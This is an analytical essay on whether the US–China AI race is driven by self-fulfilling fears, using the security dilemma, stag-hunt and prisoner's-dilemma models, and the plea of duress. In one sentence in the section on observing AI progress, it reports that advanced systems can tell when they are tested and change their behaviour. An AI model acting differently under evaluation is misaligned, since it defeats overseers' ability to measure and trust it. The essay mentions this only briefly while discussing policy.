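# Self-Fulfilling Beliefs in an AI Race and the Plea of Duress

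## The security dilemma, self-fulfilling beliefs and the plea of duress

An AI race is a contest in which companies or governments develop artificial intelligence faster and less carefully than they otherwise would because they fear that a rival will get there first. Participants often say they have no choice, because they would slow down if their rival did, but the rival will not. This is in effect a plea of duress, and American politicians made it, or something close to it, several times in September 2026.

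Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the field on 8 September and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down. The next day Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, replied on CNN that if Congress hurried into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. By 15 September he had extended the argument to any moratorium, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that if there are going to be killer robots, he would prefer "American killer robots than Chinese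 killer robots". Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman quoted in MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, doubted that China would follow if America limited itself.

President Donald Trump took a harder line. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, and he called the industry's fears "a hoax". Strictly speaking, he was not pleading duress, because someone who does so admits that the act was dangerous and blames somebody else for it, whereas Trump denies the danger. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closer to pleading duress, since he thought that AI labs should answer for what they create but that America had to stay ahead of China.

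Two Democrats disagreed with Johnson for different reasons. Senator Mark Warner accepts that there is a race and argues, in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), that the United States can adopt safety measures without losing it. Representative Greg Casar thinks that nobody can win it, because "if you win the race, you fall off the edge of the cliff". He wants a pause on the most advanced development and a verifiable treaty with China. He argues that American limits would show Beijing that Washington is serious, and that an American pause would slow China too, since Chinese developers train their models on American ones.

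The strength of the plea depends on what the racers hope to win. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most mental work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. (Casar's bill defines superintelligence as AI that humans cannot control, which makes danger part of the definition.) Some people expect either one to give its holder a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. If they are right, Trump's slogan is close to literally true and coming second would be a disaster. If the prize is a better product and a larger market share, the plea is only a complaint about ordinary competition.

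### The security dilemma

Scholars of international relations have studied this predicament since the early Cold War, when the political scientist John Herz named it the "security dilemma". *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) describes groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each must worry that another will attack or dominate it, so each gathers power to be safe. The others see that power grow, feel less safe and arm in turn. Since no group ever feels entirely secure, they keep gathering power even if none of them wants conquest.

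Herz was thinking of the atomic bomb and two hostile blocs, but he wrote of "men, or groups, or their leaders", and his reasoning also applies to companies, with one difference. Two companies in the same country have an authority above them that could impose rules on both at once, while the American and Chinese governments do not.

The British historian Herbert Butterfield independently reached much the same idea in *History and Human Relations* (1951). He called it "Hobbesian fear", after Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who described life without a common government as one of mutual dread. Butterfield attributed it more to fear and human sinfulness than to the lack of a world government. *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008) recounts that he saw no prospect of statesmen overcoming their suspicion of one another, and that Herz disagreed.

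Robert Jervis, the American political scientist who did most to develop the idea of the security dilemma, argued that it is more severe between states than between neighbours. A householder who puts bars on the windows threatens only burglars, but *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) points out that a state can seldom make itself safer without threatening others. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping lanes, and that navy threatened any country with a coast, colonies or seaborne trade. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that the German fleet was aimed at Britain, but thought the British overlooked what Germans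 knew, that the British navy could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel.

Something similar happened in September 2026. Amodei wanted democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible", because a large lead would give them room to slow down safely. China's Foreign Ministry answered that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the global governance of AI. Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed for the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, saw no real difference between the Americans who want to slow down and those who do not, because they said both want to contain China. The newspaper has its own reasons to print this, so it is poor evidence of what China's leaders privately fear, but it does show how a step meant as a precaution can look from the other side.

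According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends largely on how much a state would lose by trusting a rival and being wrong. A state can wait and see if it would survive being cheated, but not if a single blow might destroy it. He gave the American argument over the hydrogen bomb as an example. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the country had enough margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a while. Its advocates disagreed: "If we let the Russians get the super first ..." Belief in a decisive advantage from AI sharpens the dilemma in the same way today, because those who hold it think they cannot safely wait.

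### Cautious rivals and determined rivals

So far every party has wanted only to be safe, but some rivals want more, and the right policy depends on which kind one faces. Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* set out the disagreement between advocates of deterrence and spiral theorists, which teachers have since reduced to two models. In his summary, quoted in Domsalla's study notes *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, advocates of deterrence worry that an aggressor will underrate the defenders' resolve, while spiral theorists worry that each side will overrate the other's hostility.

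In the spiral model, rivals who mainly want safety drive each other into a race by misreading each other's defensive steps. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout from a course on American foreign policy, describes the sequence. One side applies pressure, expecting the other to behave better. The other side, frightened or angry, behaves worse. The first side concludes that it was too mild and presses harder, when the remedy in this model is conciliation.

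In the deterrence model, the rival has its own aims and would pursue them whatever one did. The dangerous mistake is to make concessions, and the remedy is firmness. A rival that wins a concession concludes that threats work and makes new demands. It may later disbelieve a serious warning, go too far, and start a war nobody intended.

If the United States slowed its AI development, it would calm a cautious rival, one that would hold back if it felt safe, but give the lead to a determined rival, one that would race in any case. Speeding up would alarm a cautious rival into racing, but it may be the only protection against a determined one. This is why Johnson can see a pause as a surrender while Casar sees the same pause as an opening. Much of their dispute depends on what China would do next.

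The MIT OpenCourseWare handout lists conditions that should help distinguish the cases, and two of them matter a good deal for AI. The first is whether the rival is an aggressor *and knows it*. A state that knows it is an aggressor will take any concession as weakness, while one that sincerely thinks itself innocent may respond better to conciliation even if its aims are aggressive. The second is whether the thing at stake accumulates, because conceding a resource is riskier if it makes the rival's next grab easier. A lead in AI would accumulate if good systems help to build better ones, and this is the best reason to think ordinary conciliation might fail here.

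The same handout offers a psychological account of how spirals start. Governments underestimate how aggressive their own conduct is. They believe that circumstances, above all the other side's behaviour, compelled it, and they assume that the other side knows this. When the rival reacts, they therefore see unprovoked malice. So on the spiral model, the plea "they forced us to" helps drive the spiral, because a government that sincerely believes it will not notice the effects of its own steps. The belief may still be correct, and on the deterrence model it usually is.

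It is also hard to tell which model fits. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) observed that both errors have led to war, and that states' intentions may be impossible to establish even afterwards, with every record open. British officials disagreed before 1914 about what Germany wanted, and Jervis thought nobody could yet be sure that the answer that guided British policy was right. He advised people debating policy to ask themselves what the adversary could do that they would count as evidence against their own view, advice that Domsalla also quotes. American politicians who speak of the race with China seldom say what China could do that they would count as such evidence.

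### Beliefs that make themselves true

A mistaken fear of a rival can also come true because people act on it. The American sociologist Robert Merton named this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which tells the story of the Last National Bank, a flourishing institution in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once, so as more depositors believe the rumour and hurry to withdraw their savings, the bank fails. Each depositor who withdrew money acted sensibly, given what the others were doing.

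Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that prompts new behaviour, which then makes the belief true. He applied the idea to arms. When two nations believe that war between them is inevitable, each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to bring it about. A self-fulfilling belief in an AI race would work in the same way, with laboratories and chips in place of armaments and raw materials.

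A self-fulfilling belief is hard to escape because its coming true hides the fact that it was false at first. Merton wrote that the prophet will cite the course of events "as proof that he was right from the very beginning". If America speeds up and China then does too, those who predicted a Chinese race will feel vindicated, whether China was responding to America or would have raced anyway. We can't tell which explanation is true just from the fact that both are racing.

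Merton could stipulate that his bank was sound because, as *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in a sociology handbook, remarks, it was fictional. Observers of a real race need evidence, as Merton did for his main subject, racial discrimination. White trade unionists excluded Black workers on the ground that Black workers broke strikes, but this strikebreaking virtually disappeared in the industries whose unions had since admitted them. Merton concluded that exclusion had caused the conduct that was supposed to justify it. The comparable test for AI would be for one side to hold back and see what the other did, which Johnson and Guthrie think is too dangerous.

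### Duress, necessity and a rival who demands nothing

In law and everyday morality, duress is the plea that one did wrong only because another person made a threat. For example, a gunman tells a van driver to carry stolen goods or be shot, and the driver carries them. Necessity is the plea that one did wrong to avert a greater harm, as when a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin. Lawyers commonly add that necessity justifies an act, while duress only excuses it. On this view, the hiker was right to break in, while the driver did wrong but shouldn't be blamed much for it.

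Pressure from a competitor is unlike the gunman's threat. The gunman wants the van driver to commit a particular crime and tells him to do it. No one in Beijing has ordered an American company to skimp on safety tests, and China would presumably welcome American laboratories stopping work altogether. The company or government is under pressure from its situation, as the hiker is from the blizzard. English courts have an intermediate category for such cases, "duress of circumstances", which they developed in the 1980s. In one of the first, a motorist had driven onto a pavement to escape a gang of youths, who had not demanded that he drive there. The category covers only threats of death or serious injury, so a company's fear of losing customers would fall far short. Johnson's description of defeat as "a threat to every single American" is the kind of claim that the plea requires, whether or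 not he meant it that way.

The plea of duress also requires that no safer way out existed, and that judgment depends heavily on which options are considered. Jervis reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the Persian frontier. It considers what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concludes that Britain should build. It omits the case in which neither builds. Johnson's warning similarly compares a regulated America with a racing China and omits the case in which both hold back. Whether mutual restraint was ever achievable depends on the game the two sides are playing and how far each trusts the other.

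Duress is genuine when the threat exists and putative when the person only believes it does. Suppose a man runs a red light because the people in the car behind have already attacked him once and are trying to do it again. His duress is genuine. Another man runs the light because a car has followed him for a mile with its lights flashing, but its driver only wants to tell him that he left his bag on the roof. His duress is putative. Most people would forgive him too if his mistake was reasonable, and courts also tend to ask whether it was. In an AI race, the first man corresponds to a government that faces a determined rival, and the second to one that has misread a cautious rival.

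Neither definition was made for the case of a third driver, who takes fright at a car behind him although its driver is only going home. At the next junction he reverses hard into it. The other driver, now furious, comes after him with a wheel wrench, and the frightened man escapes through a red light. The threat is real at that moment, and anyone in his seat would have fled. It is also self-made pressure, a threat that exists now but that the person who pleads it helped to bring about. Reversing into the car was his earlier act, and running the light is the later act that he wants others to excuse. A government is in the same position if it speeds up its AI programme out of fear of a cautious rival, watches the rival speed up in reply, and then cites the rival's pace as the reason it cannot slow down.

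## How a mistaken fear can start a race between two cautious rivals

Two governments can end up racing even if neither is wicked or stupid and both would prefer that neither raced. Game theorists study such cases by giving every outcome a score and asking which choice does best. In this example, two countries must each decide whether to race towards more powerful AI or hold back, without knowing what the other will choose. The table gives the scores for one country, and the other has the same scores with the roles reversed.

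| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country restrains | 4 | 0 |
| This country races | 3 | 2 |

The numbers are illustrative. Joint restraint is the best outcome for both countries, and holding back alone is the worst. Racing alone gives a country a lead, but the lead is dangerous and sours relations, so this outcome is worth slightly less than joint restraint. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if and only if it trusts the other to hold back. Jervis called it the stag hunt, after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters who stay at their posts will trap a stag, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, so he leaves only if he suspects that another hunter is about to. Jervis noticed that voicing this suspicion makes matters worse, because the others then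 doubt the man who voiced it.

Holding back is the better choice only for a side that thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to restrain. Let *p* be that likelihood. Holding back scores 4 if the rival restrains and 0 if it races, which averages 4*p*. Racing scores 3 if the rival restrains and 2 if it races, which averages 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back has the higher average when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which requires *p* to be above two-thirds.

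Suppose each government thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to hold back. Holding back then has an expected payoff of 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both race and each gets 2. If each had put the likelihood at 70 per cent, both would have held back and each would have got 4.

The two-thirds figure depends on the other scores. If holding back alone scores 1 instead of 0, a government needs to be only 50 per cent sure that its rival will hold back, and if it scores −6, it needs to be 89 per cent sure. Jervis illustrated the effect with a 1970s proposal to guarantee white Rhodesians fair payment for their property if they emigrated. He expected the guarantee to make them more likely to stay, because each was hurrying to leave mainly for fear of being among the last. If Casar is right that Chinese developers train their models on American ones, an American pause would harm the United States less than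 Johnson fears, and Washington could pause with less trust in Beijing.

### When the prize makes trust irrelevant

Now suppose that racing alone scores 5, because the winner gains a decisive advantage, and the other scores stay the same. If the rival restrains, racing earns 5 and restraint earns 4. If the rival races, racing earns 2 and restraint earns nothing. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint to a race by both. Racing averages 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every value of *p*, so a government would do better by racing even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

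The more a government would gain by racing alone, the more it must trust its rival before it holds back. When racing alone is worth 3.5, it needs to be 80 per cent sure that its rival will also hold back. At 3.9 it needs to be 95 per cent sure, and above 4 the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which no degree of trust is enough. Jervis observed that players who expect to meet again indefinitely can have good reason to cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma. But a decisive advantage would presumably remove that reason, since the loser could no longer punish the winner in the next round.

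The plea "we have to race" can rest on a belief about what the rival intends or about how much the winner will get. Johnson's warning draws on both. Trump's "Whoever wins AI, wins" is only about the prize, and if it is true, Washington gains little by working out whether Beijing is cautious.

A mistaken belief that the rival is about to race can come true when a government acts on it, in the way Merton described. But if a government races because it wrongly thinks AI will let its owner dominate the world, the rival's decision to follow does not make domination possible. If AI turns out to be an ordinary industry, the government was wrong from the start, however many others joined in. The belief can still spread, because the rival may take the first government's haste as a sign that the prize is real. Both then race for a prize that does not exist, and each can cite the other's haste as evidence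 for it.

Even the belief about intentions comes true only in part. The frightened government has made its rival race, but has not made it determined to race regardless. The government may now be right that China will race, but it is still wrong to think China would have raced anyway.

People who fear the technology itself would change other numbers in the table. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race could end with humanity losing control of AI altogether. If joint racing therefore scores −1, worse than holding back alone, while racing alone still scores 5, the game becomes Chicken. A government that thinks its rival more likely than not to race should then hold back. The plea of duress makes no sense in this game, since the rival's racing is a reason for restraint. But Jervis pointed out that in Chicken each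 side tries to convince the other that it will never give way. If the winner also falls off Casar's cliff, racing alone scores badly too, and restraint is best whatever the rival does.

### Misreading a rival's reaction

Suppose that in the assurance game, where trust does matter, the government thinks there is a 0.30 chance that its rival is determined. A cautious rival has fears of its own, so it races half the time even when unprovoked. If the government has raced first, a cautious rival races 95% of the time. These numbers are also illustrative.

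The government races first and then sees its rival racing, which should make it only slightly more suspicious. If there were 1,000 such rivals, 300 determined and 700 cautious, all 300 determined rivals would race. A careful observer remembers that his own government provoked them and expects 665 of the cautious rivals to race too. That makes 300 of every 965 racing rivals determined, so his estimate of the chance that the rival is determined rises only from 0.30 to 0.31. A careless observer forgets that his government moved first and expects only half the cautious rivals, or 350, to race. He concludes that 300 of every 650 racing rivals are determined, and his estimate rises to 0.46.

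The careless observer now thinks the rival is only 54 per cent likely to be cautious. That is below the two-thirds needed to justify a pause, so he advises his government to keep racing. The careful observer saw the same evidence but thinks the likelihood is 69 per cent, which is just enough to justify a pause. Evidence can distinguish two kinds of rival only to the extent that they would behave differently, and once the government has raced first, they behave almost identically.

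The careful observer's advice to pause also assumes that a cautious rival, on seeing a pause, will match it about 97 times in 100. That is a lot to expect of a rival that races half the time unprovoked. If it matched only nine pauses in ten, the chance of joint restraint would fall to 0.62, and the careful observer would recommend racing too. Taking one's own move into account therefore corrects an error but does not guarantee a good outcome.

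The error also compounds. If the same thing happened three rounds in a row, and each observer treated every round as fresh evidence, the careless one would end up 77 per cent sure that the rival was determined, while the careful one would be 33 per cent sure and on the edge of giving up.

The government also learns less by racing first. If it had held back, 350 of the thousand rivals would have held back too, and it would have known that those 350 were cautious. After it races, only 35 hold back. A government that moves first out of fear therefore loses most of its chance to discover that the fear was mistaken.

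Officials who assume that a rival knows their intentions are harmless are prone to this mistake. Jervis's example is Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who told senators in 1949 that any nation which thought the treaty that created NATO was aimed at it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. But Jervis also warned that people who are very alert to the security dilemma may mistake an aggressor for a frightened neighbour, as the British did with Hitler. By the same arithmetic, an observer who counted his own government's move would still go on racing if he had begun by thinking the rival 60 per cent likely to be determined, because he would finish at 61 per cent.

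### How a few determined rivals can set everyone racing

In these examples, a cautious government raced only if it saw at least a one-in-three chance that its rival would race. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, prove that a far smaller chance of meeting a determined rival can be enough to start a race, even if neither side misreads anything.

In the model, two countries decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. Each has its own cost of building, which includes political or moral reluctance as well as money, and only that country knows its cost. If neither builds, both score zero. A country that builds alone gets a small gain minus its cost. A country that refrains while the other builds suffers a large loss, greater than any country's cost of building. A few countries have costs lower than the small gain, so they build whatever the other does. Every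 other country would prefer that neither build, and builds only if it thinks the other is likely enough to do so.

Some invented figures show how the fear spreads. Let the gain from building alone be 1 and the loss from falling behind be 100, and let costs range evenly from 0 to 50. Only 2 per cent of possible rivals have costs below 1 and are determined to build whatever the other does. But a 2 per cent chance of losing 100 is enough to make every country with a cost below about 3 build as well, making 6 per cent in all. A 6 per cent chance leads countries with costs up to about 7 to build, which brings the total to 14 per cent. The next steps take it to 29 per cent, then 60 per cent, and then everyone. Officials go through all these steps in their heads before anyone builds anything. Two countries with costs of 40 both build, though neither would if it were sure the other would not.

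Whether the chain reaches every country depends on how reluctance varies among the possible rivals. Write *F*(*c*) for the share of countries whose cost is below *c*, and *d* for the loss from falling behind. Baliga and Sjöström show that if *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least as large as *c* for every possible cost, then in the only equilibrium every country builds, however rare the determined ones are. (An equilibrium is a set of choices that no party would want to change alone.) The condition holds in the example, where the product is always 2*c*. It would fail if 2 per cent of countries were determined and almost all the rest had costs between 40 and 50. A country with such a cost builds only if it sees at least about a 39 per cent chance that its rival will, and the determined 2 per cent would be too few to make it build.

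The chain can start only if neither side's true cost is known to everybody, so a country that could make its own reluctance plain to all would do some good even if its rival stayed secretive. The theorem cannot show that a real race began this way. Baliga and Sjöström say that they assume the spiral theorists are right, and that their paper therefore cannot settle the argument with advocates of deterrence.

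### What talk and costly gestures can do

Talk seems useless in this situation because every country wants its rival to refrain, whatever it plans to do itself, and so has a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström show that even if countries were honest, with those most inclined to build making threats and the rest making promises, every pair would still end up racing.

They found a less obvious pattern that does work. The countries fall into a very tough group with the lowest costs, a fairly tough group with slightly higher costs, and a normal group that includes nearly all of them. The fairly tough countries talk aggressively, while the very tough and normal ones talk peacefully. If both sides talk aggressively, neither builds, because each now knows that the other is tough but would hold back if it could count on its rival to do the same. If one talks aggressively and the other peacefully,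 both build. If both talk peacefully, normal countries hold back and very tough ones build.

No country gains by switching between peaceful talk and threats. Very tough countries sound peaceful because that gives them the best chance that the rival will not build. Normal countries do so because threats would drag them into more races. Fairly tough countries make threats because they care most about knowing what the rival will do, and they accept a higher risk of a race to find out. Their threats also separate them from the countries that sound peaceful, so fear can no longer spread through them from determined countries to normal ones. When determined countries are rare enough, almost every pair exchanges peaceful messages and then does not build, and the chance of a race falls from certain to nearly zero.

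When rivals talk, a normal country will occasionally trust a very tough one that sounded just as peaceful, and the tough one will then build alone. Baliga and Sjöström prove that any scheme of talk that prevents some races carries this risk. Talks can also fail to prevent a race because both sides may ignore what they hear. In a prisoner's dilemma talks are no use, because each side races whatever the other has said. People who believe in a decisive advantage therefore have a reason to expect little from talks with China, while those who doubt it have a reason to try them. In later work, Baliga and Sjöström study how a third party can manipulate this kind of conflict, in which some leaders are moderates whose choice depends on what they expect the other side to do.

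A rival can learn more from a country's actions than from its words if a determined country would give up too much by taking the same actions. Economists call such actions costly signals. In the political scientist Andrew Kydd's 1997 model of the spiral, as Baliga and Sjöström summarise it, some states are "greedy" and want war while others are "security seekers" who want peace. How heavily a state arms at the start can signal which kind it is, because a state that arms lightly when it could have armed heavily gives up something a greedy state would want to keep.

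To be convincing, a gesture must hurt a country that is racing more than one that means to hold back. The scores used earlier show why. Suppose a cautious country has the scores in the table, while a determined one values racing alone at 5. Without a gesture, both sides race and each scores 2. If a gesture persuades the other side to hold back, a cautious country gains 2 points by holding back as well, while a determined one gains 3 by racing alone. A gesture that takes the same number of points from every country therefore cannot work, because any loss large enough to deter the determined country would deter the cautious one too. Admitting inspectors to AI laboratories could work, since they would embarrass a country that was secretly racing but only inconvenience one that was not. A determined country might admit them and then really hold back, but that outcome would be just as good.

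Jervis recommended inspection, among other remedies, for countries that will cooperate if they expect others to. He said it cannot stop a rival from changing its mind later, but it calms immediate fears and gives warning of trouble. He also suggested, following the economist Thomas Schelling, that rivals divide one large bargain into many small ones. Each side can then check whether the other kept its last promise before making another promise itself, and it loses little if the other cheats. Two countries could slow their AI programmes step by step in the same way.

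### How AI scores on Jervis's two conditions

Some technologies make it harder than others for cautious rivals to avoid a race. Jervis proposed asking whether a weapon makes attack easier than defence, and whether observers can tell a country's defensive preparations from offensive ones. If defence is easier and looks different from attack, cautious countries can protect themselves without alarming anyone, and they can recognise one another. If attack is easier and looks the same as defence, cautious countries have to behave like aggressors, and arms races are likely. If defence is easier but looks like attack, the security dilemma persists in a milder form, which Jervis thought was the most common situation in history. If attack is easier but looks different from defence, aggression is possible, but its victims get a warning.

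Nobody knows whether AI will favour attack over defence. Rendall and colleagues list fears that it could help to invent new biological weapons, find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make possible an impenetrable missile shield. Even the shield counts as offensive by the logic that Jervis applied to nuclear weapons, because each side's safety depends on its ability to retaliate, and a country that no longer feared retaliation could attack at will. There could also be an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so fast that a small lead quickly becomes a huge one.

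The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, replies that countermeasures could defeat such attacks and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect spies to steal any advantage before its owner could use it. If they are right, racing alone is worth much less than 5, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game again. But an unjustified fear can do much of the same harm. Rendall and colleagues think that worries about a first strike could make governments quick to strike in a crisis even if those worries were baseless. European leaders before 1914 wrongly believed that attackers had the advantage, and Jervis thought this belief helped cause the war.

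Offensive and defensive AI are hard to tell apart. A Spanish diplomat quoted by Jervis said that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at", and that is truer of a general-purpose AI model than of most weapons. Rendall and colleagues note that AI could strengthen a country's cyber defences but is also a potent tool for breaching another's. When a company trains a model to write software better, the model also gets better at attacking software, whatever the company intended. Safety testing is perhaps AI's closest equivalent to a fort, since a country threatens nobody by checking its models carefully. But Jervis remarked that criminals wear bulletproof vests too, and a suspicious rival might see well-tested AI as a more reliable weapon.

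Progress in AI is also hard to observe. Rendall and colleagues say that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Advanced systems can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. Two governments may therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. Jervis hoped that cautious countries could relax because an aggressor needs time to build offensive weapons and can seldom hide them. A laboratory that improves its software in private gives no such warning. Secrecy also makes it harder for a cautious country to slow down, because its rival can't match a pause it can't see. In the worked example, the rival had to match about 97 pauses in 100.

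Some of the things a race requires are easier to monitor. Data centres are large buildings that take time to build, and a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues add that AI itself might one day help to monitor arms agreements. Inspectors who counted the chips in a data centre would know how fast its owner could race, but they would have to learn what the chips were computing to know whether the owner was racing.

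## The case that belief in an AI race is creating it

Several scholars think that the United States and China are not yet racing to superintelligence, and that Americans could start a race by insisting that one is under way. Even before ChatGPT, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considered the dangers of the "race narrative" separately from those of an actual race. An actual race gives competitors a reason to cut corners on safety and makes conflict between them more likely. But talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. An official who thinks a race is on will see a safety rule as a handicap, and a laboratory will hesitate to share safety findings with a foreign one. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which draws on that paper, predicts that a race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", will reduce precautions and cooperation.

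In the summer of 2025, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai soon afterwards where a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, reported second-hand, but the harm it describes could happen even if China were not racing.

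Talk of a race can also start one, just as the rumour in Merton's example broke the bank. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) warns that the "mere existence of such views could itself be a risk" if it adds to the sense of an arms race. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that essayists published by a Cambridge project on AI and geopolitics in June 2026 think the arms-race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling.

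### What the critics deny and what they grant

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a chapter in a 2026 book on AI. He does not deny that the United States and China compete, but he calls it a fiction that both are racing towards superintelligence and that the winner will dominate the world for good. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks the actual race to AGI is among American companies.

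If he is right, the companies' plea about China is weaker than it sounds. The US government could slow all of them at once, and the usual argument against doing so is that China would then win. A mistaken belief that China is racing could therefore keep the companies in California racing each other.

Ó hÉigeartaigh takes the prize seriously. The strong version assumes, among other things, that AI can speed up AI research and that the leader could eventually keep or widen its lead indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as finding it plausible that AI will at some point reach that stage. So he mainly disputes what Americans believe about China's intentions.

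This concession seems to threaten his argument, because a decisive advantage can make the rival's intentions irrelevant. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) try to answer supporters of racing on their own terms. They say the case for racing rests on four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever alone controls it will gain a decisive advantage, that a nation's security depends on who that is, and that some rival is racing or is likely to. They question whether AGI would bring such an advantage and whether the rival is bound to race.

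They also "do not think that we are currently in a race to AGI". By their strict definition, a country is racing only if the main aim of its actions on advanced AI is to reach AGI before others. A government could spend heavily on AI and neglect safety without meeting that test. Under a looser definition, where developers are racing if fear of a rival makes them faster and less careful, American companies may well be racing already.

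Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. They caution that only the order of these scores matters. The usual reasoning about such a game treats the rival's choice as fixed, but they argue that racing makes the rival more likely to race too.

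Some invented likelihoods illustrate the difference this makes. Suppose the rival can see what the first country does, and races 95 per cent of the time if the first country races and 20 per cent of the time if it holds back. Racing then averages 2.1 and holding back 2.4. Holding back remains the better choice as long as the rival would respond to it by racing less than 30 per cent of the time.

But a rival that valued the prize as highly as American racers do would also score 4 for racing alone and 3 for joint restraint, so if it saw the United States hold back it would race, unless it feared later punishment. The calculation favours restraint only while China values the prize less than they do. This is perhaps the best reason to worry about race talk, because American officials who call superintelligence the key to world domination may persuade Beijing that it is. If the officials are right,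 though, the belief was true from the start, and Merton's term, which covers only beliefs that start out false, does not quite fit.

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, think China has not reached this point. They say that, at least in public, it is not obviously "talking or behaving" as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They conclude that only Washington seems to be spreading the story of such a race, but that China "may feel compelled" to join one if the story takes hold.

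### How the story reached Washington

"When the Chips Are Down" (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines who spread the China story in the United States. The four trace its history through advertisements, industry papers, congressional testimony and lobbying campaigns, and compare the story with the policies its tellers wanted. Liu set out the findings in her article for Transformer, a publication about AI that Hashim edits.

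Liu dates American fears to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. A sponsored article in *The Atlantic* by the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. In 2017, according to *The New Yorker*, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, who had been courting the Chinese government two years earlier, testified to the Senate after a scandal over users' data. He warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

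Liu's article gives many later examples. The last column below includes benefits that a company merely stood to gain.

| Who invoked China | What they wanted | What they gained or stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir, a defence software company | A larger Pentagon budget for AI | Contracts worth up to $10 billion |
| Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI | A larger Pentagon budget for AI | A $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022 |
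| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | Defeat of SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests | Fewer rules for AI companies it backs |
| OpenAI | Faster data-centre building, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules | Cheaper growth and a large customer |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on exports of advanced chips | Chinese competitors with less computing power |
| Nvidia, which makes AI chips | Freedom to sell its chips abroad | Sales in China |

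Anthropic and Nvidia drew opposite conclusions from the AI race. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep powerful chips out of China, while Nvidia argued that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world. This does not show that either was insincere, since people who agree about a threat often disagree about the remedy. But it does suggest that calling AI development a race does very little to determine policy, and that each company favored a policy that suited it.

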